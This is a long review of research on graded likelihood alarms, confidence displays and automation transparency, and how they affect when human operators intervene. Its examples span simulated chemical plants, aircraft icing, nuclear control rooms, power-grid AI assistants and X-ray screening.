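As with the levels of a continuous display, grading helps a perfectly rational operator only if the best response differs between the stages. Under the earlier penalties, the operator should take over whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 2%, which includes both "likely" and "possible" warnings. If a missed failure is only five times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold rises to 17%, which lies between the failure probabilities of the two stages. With the binary alarm, the operator then does best to ignore every warning, for a total penalty of 45 over the nine detected failures. With the likelihood alarm, the operator can respond to the "likely" warnings and ignore the "possible" ones, which reduces the penalty to 20.

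Operators can also respond differently to each alarm level. *Trend Prediction and Operation Alarm Model Based on PCA-Based MTL and AM* (2024) describes a three-level alarm for a water pumping station. At yellow, staff should watch the readings more closely, and at orange they should inspect the equipment more often and look for the cause. Red means the readings are far outside their normal range and the consequences could be serious. These levels show the size of a deviation, though, so staff still need to know how often each colour precedes a real fault.

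Grading can help more when people are not perfectly rational. Of the 59 binary warnings, 15% are true, and an operator who responds to warnings at that same rate will respond to about nine and catch one or two failures. If the same operator responds to every "likely" warning and 6% of the "possible" ones, they will respond to about 14 warnings and catch six failures.

But an operator who responded to every binary warning caught nine failures. If they now ignore the lower stage because it is labelled "possible", they will miss three failures that the system detected.

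### Early experiments with a second task

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms with people who were also doing a tracking task. Participants monitored a display of four numbers and decided whether they indicated a signal. The alarm used a colour or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a signal was. Wickens and Colcombe report that grading the alarms did not affect tracking but improved monitoring when the tracking was difficult. The study had only four participants, so it is better evidence that likelihood alarms can work than of how much they help.

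*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) reports a larger test with numbers close to those in the worked example. Thirty students did a tracking task and managed fuel tanks while an alarm system monitored two engines on another screen. They had to turn from the main task and call up the engine readings to respond to an alarm. Everyone spent 30 minutes with each type of alarm.

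The binary alarm sounded 100 times, and 18 of the alarms were true. The likelihood alarm split the same total into 16 high-likelihood alarms, 14 of them true, and 84 low-likelihood alarms, four of them true. With the likelihood alarm, people responded to 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones, compared with 56% and 54% for the binary alarm. The gain in responses to true alarms was greater when the other tasks were harder.

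These rates roughly fit people responding to nearly all the high-likelihood alarms and a quarter of the others. If so, they ignored about three of the four real problems in the lower stage.

The scoring made this a sensible choice. Participants lost three points for ignoring a true alarm but gained one for ignoring a false one. Assuming they read the engine data correctly, checking an alarm was worthwhile only if it had more than a 14% chance of being true. So they should have checked every binary alarm (18% true) but none of the low-likelihood alarms (5% true). In a real aircraft, the same behaviour might be a serious mistake, because ignoring an engine fault could be far worse than making an unnecessary check.

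The benefit also depends on how many alarms are true. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, tested 40 people on a similar set of tasks. They measured how well people distinguished true alarms from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all. When the probability of an engine malfunction was 10%, people averaged 0.77 with a likelihood alarm and 0.51 with a binary one. At 90%, people responded to nearly everything, and both groups scored 0.50.

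### A top stage that was no more reliable

Student pilots did not benefit from grading in the experiments by Wickens and Colcombe. The experiments compared binary alerts with a three-level version, which added an intermediate warning for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. In the experiment with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, the pilots' tracking error was 7% higher with the three-level alert. They responded to conflicts sooner with it when tracking was easy, but later when tracking was difficult. In the experiment with more false alarms, the three-level alert made them less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

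This seems to contradict the results of Sorkin and colleagues, who found a benefit when tracking was difficult. One likely reason is that top-level alerts were about as reliable as binary alerts. In the second experiment, about 70% of each were true. The pilots therefore had no stronger reason to act on a top-level alert, and they also had to interpret an intermediate warning that was right half the time.

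With so few pilots, these results do not rule out a benefit from better-chosen levels.

### Fewer needless repairs, but no fewer missed faults

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which people repaired containers and ordered chemicals in Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated chemical plant. Across 100 containers, the binary alarm sounded 68 times and was right 43% of the time. The likelihood alarm divided these alerts into 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them true.

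People who could not check the containers responded to about 70% of the binary alarms. With the likelihood alarm, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They made fewer wrong decisions and completed more chemical orders.

But the likelihood alarm probably did not help people catch more faults. At these response rates, they would repair about 20 of the 29 faulty containers with the binary alarm and 18 or 19 with the likelihood alarm. The whole gain would come from fewer needless repairs, which would fall from about 27 with the binary alarm to 13 or 14 with the likelihood alarm.

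Participants lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault. If a missed fault had been 50 times as bad, the same responses would have made the likelihood alarm slightly worse overall. People might then have responded to more of the yellow warnings, but the experiment did not test this.

### When operators can check the raw data

Half of the 60 people in that experiment could check a container before deciding whether to repair it. One click opened a picture of coloured marks, and 16 marks instead of 15 meant the container was faulty. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of the alerts. Those with the likelihood alarm checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and they repaired the other containers with red alarms without checking.

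People with either alarm made far fewer wrong decisions when they could check the warnings, and the likelihood alarm no longer gave better accuracy than the binary one. People with the likelihood alarm still completed more orders in the other task, whether or not they could check. Being able to check therefore largely solved the problem of ignored warnings, and grading the alarms reduced the time spent checking.

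But the number of checks fell only slightly. At these rates, people made about 63 checks per 100 containers with the binary alarm and 54 with the likelihood alarm. Most alerts were in the lower stage, and people still wanted to check almost all of those. In the worked example, an operator who acts immediately on every "likely" warning and checks every "possible" one avoids only 11 of 59 checks.

Checking was also unusually easy and always gave the right answer. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made the raw data harder to check and found no benefit of likelihood alarms over binary ones. This is surprising, because avoiding a check should help more when each check takes more effort. Perhaps people with binary alarms also checked less when checking was harder, which left fewer unnecessary checks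 for graded alarms to prevent. Changing the proportions of the different types of alert did not affect performance either.

### Do people use four stages?

In their own experiment, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students a binary, three-stage or four-stage alarm, counting the green "no problem" light as a stage. Nobody could check the containers. The students responded as follows:

| System | Type of alert | True alerts | Average responses |
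|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 29 of 68 | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 15 of 52 | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 9 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 6 of 34 | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the binary alarm. Both likelihood alarms reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced missed faults. Unlike in the earlier experiment, students did not complete more orders with a likelihood alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest this was because students with the binary alarm responded to fewer alerts than before, so grading the alarms could save less time.

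The students treated the yellow stage of the four-stage alarm almost like the green light, although a container with a yellow warning had an 18% chance of being faulty. Six of the block's 30 faults were in the yellow stage, and the students ignored nearly all of them as a result.

Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared alarms with three, four and five likelihood stages in a study of 48 people. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five were no better than four.

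If people ignore the lowest warnings and respond to most of the others, a designer could get the same effect with a binary alarm and a higher threshold. A later experiment with 60 students in the same simulated plant tested this. The new binary alarm sounded only for containers that the four-stage alarm would have marked red or amber, and 69% of its alarms were true. People responded to every alarm and missed fewer faults than with any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more.

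In the same experiment, 10 of the 14 people with the four-stage alarm ignored most of the yellow warnings, and half responded to nearly all the amber ones. Many therefore treated the four stages as two, but not consistently enough to do as well as people with the simpler alarm.

This is a strong argument against adding alarm stages when operators can only respond to an alarm or ignore it. It is weaker when they can check before acting, because they get no prompt to check for the faults a high-threshold alarm misses. It is also harder to defend after an accident if the designers deliberately left out a weak warning that might have prevented it.

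### X-ray screening at three levels of reliability

More information can also make people perform worse than the automation alone. In Zhou's (2026) *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, graduate students at a simulated subway checkpoint searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items. An automated aid gave advice that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The binary alarm showed either "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

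The study yielded 18 valid datasets, six at each level of reliability, and every participant judged 100 images with each type of alarm. Zhou measured accuracy by sensitivity, or d′, which is zero when people cannot tell dangerous bags from safe ones and rises as they get better at it.

People's sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability when they used the binary alarm. With the likelihood alarm, it was highest at 80% reliability and lowest at 90%, the only level at which the two alarms differed significantly. At 90%, people using the likelihood alarm averaged 1.87. The aid alone would have scored 2.56, and people using the binary alarm scored about 11% higher than that.

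Participants who saw the four messages would have matched the aid's score if they had treated "Danger" and "Warning" as yes and the other messages as no. They scored lower, so they must have rejected good advice too often, perhaps because the less certain messages encouraged them to trust their own search. Response times did not differ significantly.

Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable aids and binary alarms or automated decisions for highly reliable ones. The results only partly support this, because the likelihood alarm was not significantly better at 70% or 80% reliability, and six people are too few to show that likelihood alarms are generally harmful at 90%. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid. This criterion is awkward because the main finding is that people with one type of alarm did worse than the aid.

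### When faults are rare

Faults in these experiments were much more common than an operator would expect in a well-run plant. In the simulated plant, 30% of containers were faulty. In the X-ray task, 30% of images contained a forbidden item. Bustamante and Bliss set the chance of a problem at 1% in any second, but that still produced 18 engine malfunctions in half an hour.

When faults are rare, even the top-stage warnings can be mostly false. If the thresholds in the worked example stay the same but the controller fails in one interval in 1,000 instead of one in 100, only 11% of the "likely" warnings are true. At one failure in 10,000, about 1% are true, and the operator has good reason to stop believing them.

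A designer can raise the upper threshold until half of the "likely" warnings are true again, but that stage will then catch far fewer failures. It would catch about 31% at a failure rate of one in 1,000, and only 8% at one in 10,000. Most detected failures would be in the lower stage, among a very large number of false warnings.

Requiring several kinds of evidence can make the top level of a graded alarm more reliable than raising the threshold on one measurement would. *Non-Contact Dual-Laser Doppler Vibrometry for Synchronous Sensing of Vibration Response Evolution* (2026) proposes three levels of warning for the collapse of unstable rock. Unusually strong vibration is enough to trigger the lowest level, which is deliberately sensitive. The higher levels also require changes in how the vibration signals relate to one another. However, 30 of the 114 segments recorded in the paper's test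 came just before a collapse, so the test does not show how the levels would perform over years in which the rock stays stable.

Engineers also struggle to measure the reliability of each stage when there are almost no true alarms. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* reports that a system looking for unusual patterns in emergency calls gave 85 alarms in 17 months, all of them false. The share of alarms that are true could still plausibly be anything from zero to about 3.5%. Engineers couldn't tell whether an alarm had a one-in-50 or a one-in-5,000 chance of being true, let alone divide the alarms into reliable stages.

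The students in the simulated plant had a much easier time learning what the stages meant. They practised on 100 containers, heard a sound after every wrong decision, and then learned the exact share of true alerts at each stage. An operator who meets one real fault in several years cannot learn those shares from experience and has to rely on the designer's estimate or simulator training.

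## What is known from control rooms and power grids?

The most realistic control-room experiments, with licensed nuclear crews, tested whether it helps to show operators what the automation is doing, but not how likely it is to be wrong. The closest test of a displayed confidence level used members of the public playing a grid operator, and a large competition on low-confidence warnings used a simulated operator. So there is much less direct evidence on uncertainty displays in control rooms and power grids than in cars.

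### How a control room differs from a car

Grid operators usually have minutes or hours to take over, while drivers have seconds. The designers of a 2021 power-grid competition assumed that operators need about 35 minutes' warning to study a problem properly, and that a warning in the last ten minutes is too late to be useful.

Operators also rarely act alone. To change how the grid is connected, they may have to agree a plan with colleagues and then telephone a substation. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators coping with more information, uncertainty, software and coordination than before. In a control room, they therefore have to notice an uncertainty display among dozens of other signals. Crews in nuclear plants also follow written procedures, so a low-confidence reading may change little unless a procedure covers how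 to respond to it.

The biggest difference from driving is that intervening can cause harm. Braking needlessly on an empty road loses a few seconds, but switching a power line may overload another one. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned controller's switching plans for a simulated grid by replaying them with four different patterns of wind power. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made the overloads much worse.

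This raises the threshold for intervening. If a needless intervention does 20 units of harm instead of 1, and a missed failure still does 50, the earlier threshold of about 2% rises to 29%. Operators also have more time to check before they act, so a control-room display may be most useful for prompting them to investigate.

### Nuclear crews and visible automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. The researchers varied how much of the automation's activity the crews could see.

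The first two experiments dealt with devices that automate individual parts of the plant. Some regulate temperature, pressure or power. Others block actions that would be dangerous in the plant's current state, keep readings within set limits, or switch groups of components on and off in a fixed order. Operators can easily overlook these devices, and may not know why a valve has closed or a pump won't start. Making the devices visible appeared to improve the crews' performance in both experiments.

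In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and took control of plant operations. Separate displays showed crews what it was doing, but the earlier benefits did not appear.

This was probably the 2009 experiment that *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes, in which automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and the crew helped when systems failed. The crews had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. A later review, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), cites a 2009 experiment in the same laboratory as evidence that showing the automation's workings can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

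It is hard to tell why the third result differed, because the automation did more than in the first two experiments and its activity also appeared on separate displays. The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Still, a learned controller that runs a whole process is more like the third kind of automation than like a device that regulates one valve, so its designers can't assume that the benefits from the first two experiments will carry over.

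Jamieson and Skraaning used performance data, video and interviews to look for moments when the 2009 crews lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. If trained crews already keep up with highly automated plants, a display designed to bring their attention back has less to improve.

### What visible activity leaves out

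A display of the automation's activity might show that it is closing a valve to reduce pressure, while an uncertainty display might show a 30% chance that the pressure reading is wrong. Operators who see only the activity have to judge for themselves whether the automation is making a mistake.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Before two fatal crashes, faulty sensors triggered it when the climb was not too steep. The pilots had no display showing that MCAS was active, and their operations manual did not mention the software.

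An activity display would have shown the pilots what was pushing the nose down. To show uncertainty as well, the aircraft would have needed evidence that the sensor was wrong, such as a second sensor that disagreed, or the fault would have remained a silent failure.

For simple devices, it may be enough to show operators what the device is doing. A device that blocks a pump from starting below a certain water level follows a fixed rule, so an operator who can see the rule and the water level can predict what it will do. A learned controller may have no rule that an operator could follow in time, so an estimate of its reliability is more valuable.

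Some automation needs neither kind of display. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers would gain little from watching it work.

Experiments outside the control room also suggest that transparency and confidence displays have different effects. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft) reports that, in a task with uncrewed vehicles, transparency helped people use automated advice more accurately, but displaying the automation's confidence did not. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when people also got a recommendation. Evidence for transparency in general may therefore not apply to confidence displays.

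### The agent-transparency model

The best-known model of how to make an automated agent transparent, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), includes uncertainty. Chen and colleagues developed it for military systems. At its first level, the operator sees what the agent is doing and trying to achieve. The second level adds the agent's reasons, and the third adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

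The 2020 review by Skraaning and colleagues, for Idaho National Laboratory, found only weak and inconsistent support for the model:

| Outcome | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, but did not always follow the levels |
| Workload | Mostly weak effects that could be due to chance, with large effects on some parts of workload in one study |
| Trust | Clear effects in one study, but only in certain blocks of trials in another |
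| Situation awareness | Several small effects in one study, none in another, and no results from three more |

The review calls the effects on situation awareness small but reports η² values of 0.6 to 0.7. η² is the share of the variation in scores that a display accounts for, so 0.6 would be a very large effect. The intended values were probably 0.06 to 0.07.

Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to treat the model as validated because the experimental displays put different information at the same level and sometimes repeated information across levels. The reviewers also wanted comparisons with a display that had no added transparency. These objections are reasonable, although two of the reviewers were not neutral, since they had run the nuclear experiments and had criticised the model before.

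A more important problem for uncertainty displays is that the third level adds predictions and uncertainty together. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, so if people do better at the third level than at the second, the improvement could come entirely from the predictions. To find out what uncertainty adds, researchers would have to show the same predictions with and without the uncertainty.

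In a later thesis at the University of Toronto (2023), Rajabiyazdi statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still help in some settings, as the first two nuclear experiments suggest.

### When a low-confidence label changes the decision

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) comes closer to testing an uncertainty display directly. In three online experiments, more than 900 members of the public played a grid operator in an area with high wildfire risk. They looked at wind forecasts and decided whether to shut off an electrical circuit before the wind passed 50 miles an hour. A shut-off prevents a fire but leaves customers without power.

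Each forecast was a line with a shaded band around it showing the range that the wind speed had a 50% chance of staying within. In the first experiment, with 296 people, some charts also had a label that gave the forecasters' confidence in the prediction as high or low. These labels described the confidence of human experts, not of an automated controller.

Participants earned five cents for each right decision. They lost two cents each time they shut off the circuit, and ten cents each time they left it on and the wind passed the limit. At those rates, shutting off the circuit earns more on average than leaving it on when the chance of dangerous wind is above 35%.

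A low-confidence label made people more likely to shut off the circuit when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. The label therefore moved them away from the better-paying choice at all three probabilities. A high-confidence label had little effect, except to increase shut-offs when dangerous wind was almost certain.

This result suggests that showing low confidence may not make operators cautious. People seem to have treated a doubtful forecast as if the true risk were closer to the middle of the range. That can be sensible if extreme forecasts are less reliable when experts doubt them. In this experiment, though, the researchers set the outcomes to match the risk shown on the chart, so reacting to the label could only reduce a participant's expected bonus.

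A controller's confidence could be misread in the same way. Suppose a display shows a 75% chance that a line will overload, with a note that confidence in the estimate is low. The operator may respond to the note by waiting, although the risk is well above the threshold for acting. A single figure that accounts for the doubt, such as 65%, would make this mistake less likely. But it would also hide how much the estimate might change with better data, which matters to an operator deciding whether to wait.

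The second experiment added icons to the label, and the third showed the confidence level on the forecast itself. Several of these designs affected decisions much as text did. In the second experiment, decisions made at medium confidence did not reliably fall between those made at low and high confidence. People found red, yellow and green icons a very natural way to show danger, while blurred and transparent icons suggested uncertainty but not danger. A red light for low confidence may therefore make an operator think the plant is in danger when only the estimate is poor.

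The participants had no training, no crew and no other work to do. They did not find out the outcome of each decision, so they could not learn to ignore the label. The results are better evidence of how people first interpret a confidence label than of how an experienced operator would use one.

### A budget for the operator's attention

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that rewarded automated controllers for warning an operator before failing. About 100 people took part. Their controllers ran a simulated grid through 24 scenarios, each up to a week long, in five-minute steps. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a power line. A controller failed when the grid could no longer supply all the demand.

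The controllers were supposed to raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions, and to identify which of three regions was in trouble. To prevent constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator an attention budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. A controller could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours before it could raise another.

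If the grid survived the whole scenario, the controller got 100 points for its alarms. If it failed after an alarm that came between 10 and 60 minutes earlier, the score was

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F,

where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the alarm named the right region and about 0.67 if it did not. A failure without a well-timed alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the rest depended on how cheaply and reliably the controller ran the grid.

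The paper's scores do not quite fit this formula, but they do fit if the timing error, |35 − t| / 25, is squared, which reduces the penalty for moderate errors. An alarm for the wrong region 45 minutes ahead would get 40 points under the printed formula, but the controllers received 56.

The two best controllers each survived 16 of the 24 scenarios:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 | 8 |
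| Failures with a well-timed alarm | 5 | 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Judging by their scores, only one of the nine well-timed alarms named the right region. In six of the seven other failures, the closest alarm came ten minutes beforehand, often after the opponent had disconnected an important line. That was too late under the competition's rules, although ten minutes would be a very generous warning for a driver.

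Most of the alarms were probably false. The winning controller ran the grid for about 132 days in total, so at 0.63 alarms a day it raised about 83. If one alarm preceded each of the five failures it warned of in time, about 6% of its alarms gave timely warning of a failure. For the runner-up, about 4% did. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, because the controller may have only just avoided a failure, but an operator would still have seen no blackout follow them.

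The scoring rule did little to discourage this. A false alarm used up only part of the controller's budget, and a controller with a full budget lost nothing by using the part it would soon recover. It could raise an alarm every 16 hours indefinitely without running out.

The competition modelled the operator only as this budget. Nobody read the alarms, studied the problem or took control, and an alarm did nothing to prevent the blackout that followed. The competition also left out the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less after repeated false alarms. A false alarm used up no more attention than a true one, and even 20 false alarms did not make the simulated operator less responsive. The competition shows that designers can train and compare controllers on when they ask for help, but it does not show that the alarms would have helped a person.

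Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm rule on two controllers, one that did nothing and one that searched for good actions. Both failed in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave a well-timed alarm before 14 of the do-nothing controller's failures, but before only 10 of the searching controller's. An improved rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13.

A controller that does nothing fails predictably, because an overloaded grid with a missing line will probably collapse. A better controller can often rescue the grid, which makes many alarms unnecessary, and its remaining failures have less obvious causes. As controllers improve, failures become rarer and may also become harder to predict. This result suggests that the earlier calculation of false alarms may have been optimistic in assuming that the warning system stays equally good as the controller improves.

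### What grid operators have tried

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, has an AI-based tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool recommends ways to relieve congestion over the next 24 hours, and operators make all the decisions. It shows them several plans, with the evidence for and against each, instead of one plan to accept or reject.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Every operator completed the 11 tasks, four of them without help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated workload at zero and usability at 92, but the researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done so well on the tasks.

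We can learn little about intervention from these results. The tool never gave poor advice during the test, so the operators had no errors to catch. A workload of zero also suggests that the sessions were much easier than a difficult night in the control room. The tool still had no way to measure its own uncertainty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, 2025) lists this ability among the things the tool needs before operators can trust it appropriately.

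Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. The day before, they have plenty of time but the weather is hard to predict, and the forecast improves as the time left to decide shrinks.

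The same confidence figure can therefore call for different responses. If a plan has a 60% chance of working tomorrow because the wind is uncertain, the operator can prepare a second plan and wait for a better forecast. Waiting will not help much if the 60% applies to the next ten minutes. A control room display needs to show whether the uncertainty is likely to shrink, and by when.

Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working for each stage. A day ahead, operators would compare plans for several possible forecasts. During the day, they would prepare a series of plans to adopt as conditions changed, and the system would alert them if conditions went beyond what a plan could handle. In an emergency, they would get a single plan as fast as possible. This kind of alert has an advantage over a general confidence figure because the operator knows what has gone wrong and which plan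 it affects. Koster and colleagues have not yet tested whether these design proposals improve decisions.

AI4REALNET, a European research project, may lead to better tests. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (2026) reports that the project's software will include modules for estimating uncertainty. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the project has also defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with methods for measuring operators' trust and workload. To show whether displaying uncertainty helps, the tests would need to include bad advice and compare operators who see the uncertainty with operators who don't.

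### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for operators who supervise the fuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. At that point, a separate emergency system automatically stops the fuelling, which is costly and disruptive. A forecast could let operators slow the flow or turn on ventilation before the shutdown.

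Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then predicts how much hydrogen will reach each part of the room. The system never acts by itself, but would show operators the predicted concentrations, a map of how certain those predictions are, and advice in three stages, somewhat like a likelihood alarm.

Flehmig and colleagues tested the system on recorded and simulated leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. Its uncertainty estimates were too cautious, although the researchers describe them as well calibrated. Ranges that should have contained the true concentration 50% of the time contained it 88% of the time, and 90% ranges contained it 99% of the time.

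Caution is better than overconfidence here, but it makes the display less useful. The 95% ranges were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, about three times the 4% concentration at which hydrogen can burn. An operator who sees a range of 0% to 12.8% learns almost nothing about whether the concentration will pass 4%. The ranges may be narrower at low concentrations, but the central forecast was still off by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the system had to estimate the size of the leak itself. The system also tended to underestimate the largest leaks, so its forecasts could be too low when the danger was greatest.

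No operators took part in the tests. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty map helps only if people interpret it correctly. They would like operators to help develop such systems from the start. Where that isn't possible, they recommend training operators to read the estimates or adding a layer that marks unreliable forecasts.

They also advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high, by turning on a safety measure. Fygenson's participants did this when the risk was low, but at higher risks a low-confidence label made them less likely to take the protective action. Training would therefore have to cover both what the map means and what to do about a doubtful forecast. An untrained operator who sees only the label "unreliable" could disregard a forecast of dangerous gas.

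## Does a confidence score help people know when to overrule a decision aid?

A confidence score changes how often people accept a decision aid's advice, but it doesn't always improve their decisions. A decision aid recommends an action, and the person decides whether to follow the recommendation. The score is useful if it helps the person tell good advice from bad, and in an emergency it has to do so in time for them to act.

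### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Here "reliance" means accepting advice, not trusting a silent alarm.

A display can easily reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and someone who used to accept all its advice now rejects it in the 30 cases with the lowest scores. If the scores are meaningless, about six of those 30 pieces of advice will be wrong, so the person avoids about six mistakes and makes about 24 new ones. If 15 of the 30 are wrong, the person breaks even. When both mistakes are equally bad, rejecting low-scoring advice pays off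 only if more than half of it is wrong and the person chooses something better instead.

To show whether a score helped, researchers therefore need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

### Pilots with ice on the aircraft

Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall. The recovery from a tail stall is roughly the opposite of the recovery from a wing stall, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse and has little time to correct the mistake.

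McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

Pilots with the updated confidence score had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the fixed reliability figure as 70% and reports that pilots who had only this figure made twice as many errors. Those pilots also followed the aid more often when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy.

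In research on decision aids, the reversals come closest to addressing timely intervention. To reverse a response, a pilot has to give up a diagnosis in the middle of an emergency, which is probably easier if the pilot knows that the aid was only 55% confident in it. The pilot has also seen how the aircraft has responded since, evidence the aid didn't have when it made its recommendation.

However, a pilot can reverse more often without reversing sooner. The drop in stalls suggests that at least some reversals came in time, but better first responses could also explain it. The display also showed the aid's confidence on the previous few trials, so pilots may have learned as much from those earlier readings as from the current one.

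It isn't clear how much attention the display took. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure that happened once in each session, and nobody in either group noticed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that this task couldn't have shown a difference between the groups, because everyone failed it.

### Combat identification

Soldiers face a similar problem when deciding whether an unknown figure is an enemy. In one kind of combat-identification system, a device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the figure may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

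As with alarms, what that silence means depends on base rates as well as on the equipment. If one transponder in five fails and half of all figures are friends, 17% of the silent figures are friends. That share rises to 64% if nine in ten figures are friends. A useful display would therefore show the chance that a particular figure is a friend, rather than the reliability of the device.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested a confidence display in a simulated military task. Forty-one students looked at a radar image for one second and decided whether it contained an enemy target. An aid then gave a perfectly calibrated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% that there was a target.

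With clear images, the students reported a target 34%, 52% and 77% of the time at the three confidence levels. At 75% confidence, they also reported a target in 63% of the images that had none, compared with 36% when they had no advice. Spain and Bliss describe this increase in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence.

But the students probably gave the score too little weight. Judging from their answers, they were right about 70% of the time both when the aid's confidence was 75% and when it was 25%. Someone who ignored the image and answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time. That strategy produces even more false alarms at 75%, but it is still better if both kinds of error are equally bad. The students' answers roughly matched the stated probabilities, much like the responses to unreliable alarms in Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical plant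 study.

The effect of a confidence score also depended on the aid's reputation. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, but it gave both groups the same confidence levels. When the images were poor and the aid showed 75% confidence, students who thought it was advanced reported a target in about 20 of 24 images, compared with about 18 for those who thought it was obsolete. The experiment provides evidence about accuracy and acceptance, but not about speed.

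### What the person has to know

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people trusted an AI system's recommendations more when it displayed high confidence, and were more likely to accept them, but their decisions were no better. According to Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, this was because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so even when they knew to doubt it, they had no better answer of their own.

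A confidence score can improve joint accuracy only if the person does better than the aid in the cases that the aid marks as doubtful. Suppose an aid has 95% confidence in 80 cases and 60% in another 20, and that both figures are calibrated. Two people would get the following numbers right by themselves:

| | 80 confident cases | 20 doubtful cases | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 76 | 12 | 88 |
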